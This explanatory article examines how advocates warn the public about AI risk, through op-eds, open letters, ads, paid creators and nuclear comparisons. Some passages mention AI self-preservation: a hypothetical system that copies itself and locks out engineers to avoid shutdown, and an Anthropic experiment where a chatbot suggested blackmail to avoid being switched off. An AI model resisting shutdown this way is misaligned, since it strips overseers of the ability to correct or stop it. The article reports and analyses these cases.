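# Warning the public about AI risk: weapon comparisons, emotional appeals and calls to action

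## What a public warning about AI has to achieve

In a public warning about artificial intelligence (AI), researchers, executives or campaigners tell general readers that advanced AI could do serious harm. Since 2014 they have issued these warnings in newspaper articles, open letters, books, films and paid advertising. Many of them compare AI to nuclear weapons or describe what terrorists could do with it. Much of their audience knows the technology from daily life. At least 700 million people use a leading AI system every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Anyone issuing a warning therefore has to tell people who ask a chatbot for recipes that the same technology could endanger them.

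### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write ten thousand letters to pensioners, each in the voice of a worried grandchild. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use it in cyberattacks. They are less sure about the worst cases. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop such a novice.

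Loss of control is harm that an AI system does while pursuing goals that its makers did not intend and cannot stop it from pursuing. It can happen without anyone meaning harm. For example, a company might order an AI system to keep its website running at all costs. The system might then treat a shutdown as a failure, copy itself to computers elsewhere and lock the engineers out.

Experts disagree about how much has to go wrong before "loss of control" applies. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and on evidence up to December 2025 they judged that current systems lacked the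 capabilities for that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively hand control over. It notes that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, though this falls short of showing that they could cause a full loss of control. Whether it is accurate to write that AI is "already out of control" may therefore depend on the definition used.

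Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Misuse, such as creating a plague, and loss of control could both lead to one of these outcomes, but most cases would not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. The first kind is a catastrophe, but only the second is existential, because humanity never regains control over its future, even if everyone survives.

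### Framing and persuasion

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress so that the audience weighs its existing beliefs differently, whereas persuasion means getting someone to adopt a new belief or change an old one. Behavioural economists also use "framing" more narrowly, for the wording of a single risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an event that will not happen 90% of the time, which sounds less likely than one that will happen 10% of the time.

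The broader kind of framing is easiest to see with one fact and several writers. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, that is, the flaws through which an intruder can get in. Here is the same result as a weapon, as an unsafe product and as a threat to jobs:

- "AI can find three out of four of the holes that hackers use to break in. We would not hand any other weapon like that to strangers."
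- "Companies are selling a program that can find three out of four of the holes in other people's software. We do not let drug companies decide for themselves what is safe to sell."
- "Finding security holes used to take a trained professional. A machine can now find three out of four of them."

A warning can give the same number whether it compares AI to a weapon, a product or a machine that does people's jobs, but each comparison draws on a different belief. Readers may believe that dangerous weapons should be locked away, that manufacturers must answer for what they sell, or that a machine which does your work may cost you your wages. The comparison also affects which remedy they want. Someone who has read about a weapon will probably want to restrict who can use it, while someone who has read about a product will want tests before it goes on sale. A worried employee may care about neither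 and want retraining or a slower rollout.

Each version also leaves out something that weakens it. Defenders can use the same agent to find and fix security holes, and Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so the comparison with an unregulated drug is a little unfair, though most of those commitments are voluntary. Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, only some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

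None of the three versions brings a reader closer to believing in loss of control, so the writer has to persuade them of it. In *Effective AI Outreach*, the campaigner Noah Wilson describes a doubt he often heard from friends and family, that AI is a machine without desires and so would have no reason to turn on anyone. A writer can't simply stress something these readers already believe, because they first have to accept that a system can do damage while following an instruction literally, without wanting anything as a person does. Wilson found that a short explanation of this often worked. His evidence comes from private conversations with people who presumably liked him and may have been easier to persuade than strangers.

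### The op-ed

An op-ed (short for "opposite the editorial page") is an opinion article that a newspaper prints by someone outside its staff. Editors rarely allow more than about 1,000 words, and many want fewer. Readers did not go looking for the subject and can stop reading at any point.

In that space a writer can defend one claim. The full argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, needs a good deal more. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critic's essay, lists its premises:

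- superintelligence is possible in principle and practical to build;
- it would be more or less all-powerful from a human point of view;
- it would be unfriendly to humanity by default;
- engineers could align it with human values, but only with great difficulty;
- current research methods can produce it;
- today's chatbots are a major step towards it.

Readers dispute each of these claims. An 800-word op-ed has room for only about 130 words on each, even without an opening or a request. So the writer skips the technical explanation and relies on the authority of famous scientists or on a comparison to a danger readers already accept, such as the atomic bomb. The article usually ends with a single request because there is no room to justify a second.

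A short op-ed can reach someone a technical paper would not. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who by his own account knew nothing about AI, came across a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI politics. His case is an anecdote and doesn't show how Yudkowsky's article affected its many other readers.

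### Why advocates turned to the public

For years, people who worried about advanced AI mostly raised their concerns with researchers, executives and policymakers rather than the public. They feared that wider attention would set off a race to build the systems that frightened them. Transformer argues that this fear was reasonable in hindsight, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the idea of extinction by AI to many readers but also helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start the company.

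Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits quiet work with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules; the British government's AI Security Institute, which hired experts from leading companies to evaluate models; and parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. The industry also began to spend on elections through groups such as Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, which has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million.

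Some advocates concluded that they needed voters. Their reasoning depends on salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they think matter, not how worried they say they are when asked. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that politicians in democracies respond to issues the public ranks high, while elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome on issues it ranks low, which in AI policy favours the companies. They conclude that anyone who wants rules the companies oppose must first move AI up the public's list of priorities.

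A public warning about AI can win readers' agreement and still achieve very little, because many readers already agree but worry more about other things, such as their rent. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Wilson points to the same gap, which he finds odd, in a 2023 American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. In that survey, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life.

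The evidence that salience produces policy is fairly good for issues other than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on civil rights, climate and gun laws, along with a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians credit with some policy change since 1945. Wilson adds the mass movements against nuclear weapons, which came before the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the missile treaty of 1987. But these are mostly lists of successes, with no count of the campaigns that failed, and a treaty that follows a protest may also have had other causes. For AI, the link between salience and policy is an inference from these cases.

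ControlAI, a British nonprofit, now pays popular video makers to cover AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026.

### The case against a mass movement

In his September 2025 post *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy commentator Anton Leicht argues that such a movement will probably do more harm than good. In his view, people join a movement for a specific demand and treat any change to it as betrayal, but nobody yet knows which AI policies will turn out to be useful. If campaigners had rallied the public in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, they would be stuck with a demand that later systems have made unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because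 everyone could watch the number of deaths. There is no similar measure for the risk of extinction, so members can't tell whether they are winning.

A movement without a fixed demand is also easy to take over. Leicht expects that people would join out of anger at technology companies, or fear for their jobs or the environment, and that these concerns would soon determine its demands. Politicians could then satisfy its members with rules that do nothing about the most severe risks.

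He also worries about credibility. Politicians care about a few thousand callers because they take them as a sign of what millions feel. Once it comes out that wealthy donors organised the callers, the calls no longer show that, and officials may start to dismiss genuine concern too. Experts who work quietly would also lose credibility, because the public would know "AI safety" mainly from its loudest protesters.

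Much of this is prediction, but at least two incidents fit it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He has said he regrets the words. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

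Confrontation does not always backfire. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, yet her organisation credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates where the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts the public would see them that way in AI safety, where the same funders may support both.

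Both camps can cite the Senate's 2025 vote on a federal moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove it, and Leicht himself credits popular opposition, whose most visible champions were the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. But he says the opposition worked because senators thought it was genuine, and that PauseAI played only a small part. Campaigns to manufacture more such concern are a needless risk if it keeps growing unaided, but if it fades or shifts to other demands, the advocates who stayed away will have no say in what comes next. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result.

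Leicht disagrees with Trippenbach and colleagues less than the title of his post suggests. He favours groups that each speak for one constituency, such as artists, workers or young people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him with approval on the dangers of a movement about AI safety alone, and extinction ranked last in their own message test. They would begin with jobs and children, then move on to safety tests, audits and legal liability, which could also guard against catastrophe. They concede that the effort might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

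### The parts of a message

Suppose a physicist publishes an op-ed headlined "AI is the new atom bomb" that describes a city in ruins and tells readers to call their senator. The physicist has chosen a form (the op-ed), a comparison (the bomb), an emotion (fear) and a request (the call). Any one of these choices can fail even if the others work. A reader may finish the article, accept the comparison and feel afraid, but still not call because she doesn't believe one call would change anything.

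## Op-eds, open letters and advertising, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a warning about AI in The Independent, headlined *Stephen Hawking*. It was far gentler than one headlined "AI is the new atom bomb". The science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and the four did not want readers to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

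They began with dangers their readers could already picture. Armies were considering weapons that choose their own targets (the subject of *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that Russell helped to make), and AI might bring great wealth and upheaval to the economy. They then turned to machines that improve their own design until they can outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders. They separated misuse from loss of control by arguing that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all.

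They compared AI to the arrival of aliens. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they asked, would we just reply that we'd leave the lights on? The comparison doesn't require the visitors to be hostile, because it would be foolish not to prepare either way. But aliens would arrive whatever people did, whereas people are building AI and could decide not to, so a reader who accepts the comparison will think about preparing for AI and probably not about stopping it.

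The request was just as mild. The four complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofits did serious research on these questions, and ended by saying we should all ask ourselves what we can do now. That gives a newspaper reader nothing specific to do. Rich donors could act on it more easily. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy people from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, though crediting one article with that would be an overstatement.

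### The pause letter

One of the nonprofits the four named was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute's staff wrote an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, after consulting Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter accused AI companies of racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control.

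The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also urged lawmakers to create a dedicated regulator, establish liability for harm and provide public money for safety research, among other measures.

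The institute took its precedents from biology. A footnote in the open letter lists technologies that society has held back, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some gene-splicing experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar suits a temporary pause better than the atomic bomb would, because the biologists stopped and then started again. However, they were not competing for customers as the AI companies were.

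Most of the letter's authority came from its signatories. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 on the first day, among them Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The institute's website now shows 31,810, although two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported 50,000 within two months of the letter. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added people who had never signed.

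For *Why They're Worried*, the same two students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line, and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

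Several signatories wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and about three quarters of their emails brought no contribution. Signatories who had since watched the companies carry on may also have remembered themselves as less hopeful than they were. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that everyone who signs a letter wants what it asks for.

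Critics objected to the letter's choice of dangers. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of language models whose writers replied within days. In a statement published by the research institute DAIR (2023), they said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrating in a few hands. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety were all risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

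The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported rules on present harms, including the EU's AI Act. That reply addresses the charge of indifference but not the complaint about emphasis. The letter has one question on propaganda and one on jobs, followed by the question of whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us.

No company announced a pause. The institute said the letter could still help build the political will for regulation, and noted that UNESCO had used it to press governments on AI ethics. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a shorter statement on the risk of extinction (Goudarzi, 2023).

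### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. Yudkowsky (2023) made his case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, the day the letter came out. He said the magazine gave him one day to write it.

His central claim is that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He calls this the obvious outcome, not a remote possibility. The argument has four steps:

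- Nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people.
- An AI that doesn't care about them will use the atoms in their bodies for something else.
- People would lose the resulting conflict as surely as a ten-year-old loses to a top chess program.
- They get only one attempt, because nobody survives the first failure to learn from it.

Yudkowsky argues that a computer program could kill people because laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences sent by email, so a clever enough system could have them build artificial life. He also argues that humanity would lose to such a system, telling readers to picture an entire alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed. Hawking and his co-authors had earlier used aliens to argue that humanity should prepare.

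The second step needs the most support and gets very little. Noah Wilson's friends and family doubted that a machine without desires would have any reason to turn on people. Yudkowsky offers readers with that doubt little more than the remark about atoms and the assurance that many researchers agree with him. Most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec did not agree. Yudkowsky also explains that the danger doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, but then discusses that question for several paragraphs, which is a lot in a short article.

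Yudkowsky then describes a message his partner sent him on 16 March about a child, Nina. His partner wrote that Nina had lost a tooth on the same day that GPT-4 excelled on standardised exams, and that it was all going too fast. He concludes that when insiders talk about the grief of thinking a daughter won't get the chance to grow up, it is too late to haggle over a six-month pause. After listing his demands, he says they would give Nina a chance to live, and he ends by mentioning children who did nothing wrong.

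A child with a gap in her teeth is familiar to most readers and far easier to picture than eight billion deaths, so a parent may remember the passage long after forgetting the chess program. But the passage is weak evidence. One couple's fear doesn't show how likely the danger is, and presenting a single email as "the insider conversation" suggests that most insiders felt the same way.

The demands follow from the claim. Yudkowsky thinks that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so six months would achieve almost nothing. He wants governments to:

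- ban large new training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for armed forces;
- shut down the large clusters of computers on which companies train their most powerful systems;
- cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years;
- track every graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip used for training) that anyone sells;
- make agreements that stop the work from moving to another country;
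- enforce the ban with military force if they have to.

### The dispute over airstrikes

Yudkowsky makes that last demand in one sentence. If a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, he writes, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph he adds that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is needed to reduce the risk of large training runs.

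He was describing what states should do to protect a worldwide ban once they had agreed on one, but many critics read this as a call for violence. Some implied that he wanted to bomb data centres in his own country immediately, and others said he wanted to use nuclear weapons on them, but he had written neither.

More careful critics pointed to the words "outside the agreement". Countries that sign an ordinary treaty accept its inspections and penalties, but here the members would attack a country that had never signed, for something it built inside its own borders. That looks more like preventive war than treaty enforcement. If that country were China, the attack might start a nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at a few per cent could be very worried about AI and still think the risks of such an attack far outweigh the benefits.

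Defenders replied that treaties on dangerous weapons also ultimately depend on force. They argued that few people would be shocked if other governments threatened a country that refused to join the convention against biological weapons and then openly built them. A clear threat might never need to be carried out, since most small countries would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions first. Israel's bombings of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 are partial precedents, and neither led to a full-scale war. But Israel acted alone both times, against countries without nuclear weapons, so the raids are weak evidence of what would happen if a coalition struck a nuclear power.

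Yudkowsky defends the sentence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He distinguishes lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid by following the rules, from violence by individuals. He argues that individual violence would not even work, because if someone ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips and carry on. He says he spelled out the airstrike because wars often start when a government misjudges what others will do. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness.

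His test case is North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built a secret data centre, he thinks other countries should tell it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept that risk.

He is right that asking for a law differs from asking for violence in the street, and that people attributed to him things he didn't say. The objection about countries that never signed is harder to dismiss. He answers that superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so no country can have the right to opt out. This follows if the premise is true, but many of the people the sentence alarmed did not accept the premise. An op-ed writer with a few hundred words to establish that AI could kill everyone takes a large risk by also asking readers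 to accept a possible war.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* recounts how the network's correspondent Peter Doocy put Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". She and several others in the room laughed, according to The Independent. She then said that the administration had had a "comprehensive blueprint" in place since October. Few op-eds prompt a question at a White House briefing, but the laughter suggests that at least some people there found the claim too strange to take seriously.

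### The book and the superintelligence statement

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for most of its history did technical research. By 2024 it had put policy and communications first. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

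The following year Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes the claim of the TIME article. The book had room for steps in the argument that the article rushed through. One reviewer, whom MIRI (2025) quoted on social media, praised its parables about how hard it is to predict where an evolutionary process will lead. The parables bear on the doubt about a machine without desires, because training an AI resembles evolution in that developers reward results and do not write the system's drives themselves.

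MIRI also reported that the New Yorker had put the book on its list of the year's best so far. This attention doesn't show how many readers the book convinced. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, interviewed one of its two authors and afterwards told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The newspaper also found that an account in the name of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had posted about the book. This is uncomfortable for its authors, but it doesn't prove that the book motivated the attack.

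In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (its website gives the date as 22 September). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in gives ordinary people a say, which the 2023 letter did not. The statement names no model and sets no fixed length for the ban, so its demand doesn't go out of date when a new system appears, as the 2023 letter's demand, which was tied to GPT-4, did. It doesn't compare AI to aliens or weapons.

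The signatories had changed too. The pause letter's best-known names came from technology and research. In *Protect what's human*, a 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper The National, Combs lists people from well outside those fields: Prince Harry, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The institute's website shows 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the pause letter. Prince Harry's name doesn't make the technical claim more credible, but it may attract people who would never read a letter from computer scientists. Adding a name to a website takes very little effort, though, and the 2023 interviews suggest that some of these people wanted a discussion more than a ban.

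### Advertisements about children and work

A few months later, in February 2026, the institute spent $8 million on an American advertising campaign that did not mention superintelligence. Combs describes the advertisements, which ran under the slogan "Protect What's Human". In one, which lasts a minute, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator says that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say". The other advertisement, about work, begins with "Our hands built America" and ends with a request to regulate AI.

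The two one-minute ads are too short to argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and they don't depend on that argument. They compare a person with a machine that takes that person's place, as a friend to a child or as a worker, which viewers can judge from their own lives. Megan Garcia also endorsed the campaign. She had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot, and she later settled. Because her son had already died, viewers can grieve for him without accepting any forecast, whereas Yudkowsky asked readers to grieve for a girl who might die one day.

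Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended starting from jobs and children, and the institute's advertisements take a similar approach, though it may not have taken the idea from them. The drawback is that "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A parent who wants an age limit for chatbots can agree with every word and have no interest in a ban on superintelligence. Anton Leicht expects campaigns like this one to lose their original purpose in this way. The organisers described their position as "pro-human" and said they were not against technology.

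According to Combs, Americans were already becoming more anxious about AI when the campaign began, mainly over jobs and AI tools falling into the wrong hands. Concern would probably have kept rising without the advertisements, so it would be hard to tell from later polls whether the money was well spent.

### Paying online creators

Viewers choose to watch creators they like, whereas advertisements have to interrupt them. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported from Berkeley, California, on the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers. Fellows had to devote 60% of their work during it to AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe. The dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and someone who had been making videos about novels.

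The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Green's programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Green leans towards thinking that the danger it warned about isn't real, but he says he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. Like the scientists who signed the pause letter without expecting a pause, he passed on a warning that he only partly shared. Paying creators may make it easier for campaigners to reach large audiences, but campaigners can't be sure that the creators will stress what the campaigners care about most.

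Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might otherwise never hear from people in AI safety. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a nonprofit called Palisade Research, told the fellows that nobody outside the field would understand its vocabulary. He had practised on strangers in bars and taxis, and found that saying "I think we might all die" usually made them want to hear more. People who stay in a conversation with a friendly stranger may be more receptive than most.

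Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described how the search for viewers can change a message. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Only the title had changed, so the new word probably accounted for much of the increase. View counts don't measure what people believed after watching.

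David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, says that spending on both sides has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from what AI is doing to civil rights. Critics made much the same objection to the pause letter three years earlier.

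### Warnings from inside the companies

During 2026, people who build AI began to give similar warnings in public. Company staff did so in July with *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI (September 2026) listed his three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk, who had signed the pause letter and now has his own AI company, posted "Dario is right".

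This removed one of the outside advocates' oldest difficulties. In 2023 Yudkowsky complained that more researchers expected a catastrophe than dared to say so in public, and campaigners had to ask readers to believe something the companies' own leaders seldom stressed. Now campaigners can quote those leaders. It is also harder to blame the alarm on outsiders. That spring Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told reporters that incendiary talk from "doomers" was behind the firebomb at Altman's home.

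However, the companies' remedy is much weaker than the campaigners'. Amodei's proposals would let companies keep building more powerful systems, but more slowly and with outsiders watching. MIRI, which has a campaign planned for November 2026, wants governments to shut that work down. Advocates who used to spend most of their time arguing that the danger was real must now explain why the companies' own promises won't deal with it. That may be harder, because a busy reader could reasonably conclude from the headlines that the people in charge have noticed the problem.

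Quoting Amodei also has drawbacks. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump had already accused safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. An Anthropic executive's call for the whole industry to slow down gives them more material for that accusation. Some campaigners are also uneasy about the movement's ties to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that many people in the movement risk being too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

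## Comparing AI to nuclear weapons

Altman and Amodei had signed an earlier public warning in May 2023, a one-sentence statement on extinction, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It said that reducing the chance of extinction by AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion.

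The sentence is about priority. It contains no probability, no account of how AI would kill people and no proposal for a law. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one per cent could sign it, because a one per cent chance of everyone dying still amounts to a great many expected deaths. Someone who expects extinction could sign it too. The sentence also doesn't imply that AI works like a bomb, just as a town council can give flood defences and road safety equal priority without believing that the two dangers work the same way.

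The headlines encouraged a different reading. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Engadget's report, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, had a similar headline, and *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI's campaign, still opens with much the same words. All three turn a judgment about how much attention the problem deserves into one about how large the danger is, and omit the statement's mention of pandemics. A reader who sees only "AI" and "nuclear war" together can easily assume that AI is being compared to a nuclear bomb.

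Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before anyone built the atomic bomb. But only some of the dangers he had in mind resemble a weapon. He also compared AI to COVID-19, which few people had worried about in advance. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes an email in which he described "numerous pathways" to disaster, including bioweapons made with AI.

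### Three meanings of "AI is a weapon"

A writer who calls AI a weapon may be making any of these claims:

- People will use AI to destroy. If so, governments should keep capable systems away from terrorists and hostile states, for example by guarding the models and restricting the sale of chips.
- AI may destroy without anyone choosing to. Keeping it from terrorists doesn't solve this, because the same thing could happen in the most responsible laboratory. Governments would have to limit what anyone may build until developers can show that they can control it.
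- States will race to have it first. A government that believes this might want a treaty, a way to threaten its rivals or simply a bigger budget for its own programme.

A policy that reduces one of these dangers can make another worse. If a government moved all its advanced AI work into one heavily guarded military laboratory, terrorists would find it much harder to steal a model. But the guards could do very little about a system that its developers had lost control of, and rival governments would probably speed up their own work in response.

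ControlAI asks governments to prevent anyone, anywhere from creating superintelligence. That request makes sense if, as the group believes, nobody can control such a system. A reader who thinks the danger is misuse will wonder why a democratic government shouldn't build one and restrict access to it.

### The comparison, property by property

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works mostly justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, and they also list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The table lists the properties that matter most to a public warning.

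| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Destroyed two cities in 1945 and could kill hundreds of millions of people | Could cause extinction, according to many experts, but has caused no comparable disaster | For the possible harm, but not for the proof of it |
| Civilian use | None for a warhead | Hundreds of millions of users | No, though nuclear power is a closer match |
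| Scarce physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Fairly well, until someone releases or steals the finished model |
| Ease of copying | Every warhead needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy it | No |
| Visible tests | Explosions that other countries can detect | Training and tests inside data centres | Only in part |
| Deterrence | An attacker expects retaliation | No agreed point at which a rival should respond | Doubtful |
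| Owner's control | A warhead does nothing until someone launches it | A system might act against its owner's wishes | No |

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear weapons in its consequences rather than its physics, since both could do catastrophic and irreversible harm. But after Hiroshima nobody had to be persuaded that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and Hatz reports that several scholars see no similar agreement about AI. An op-ed writer who mentions Hiroshima is therefore using the certainty of a past event to support a forecast about something that hasn't happened.

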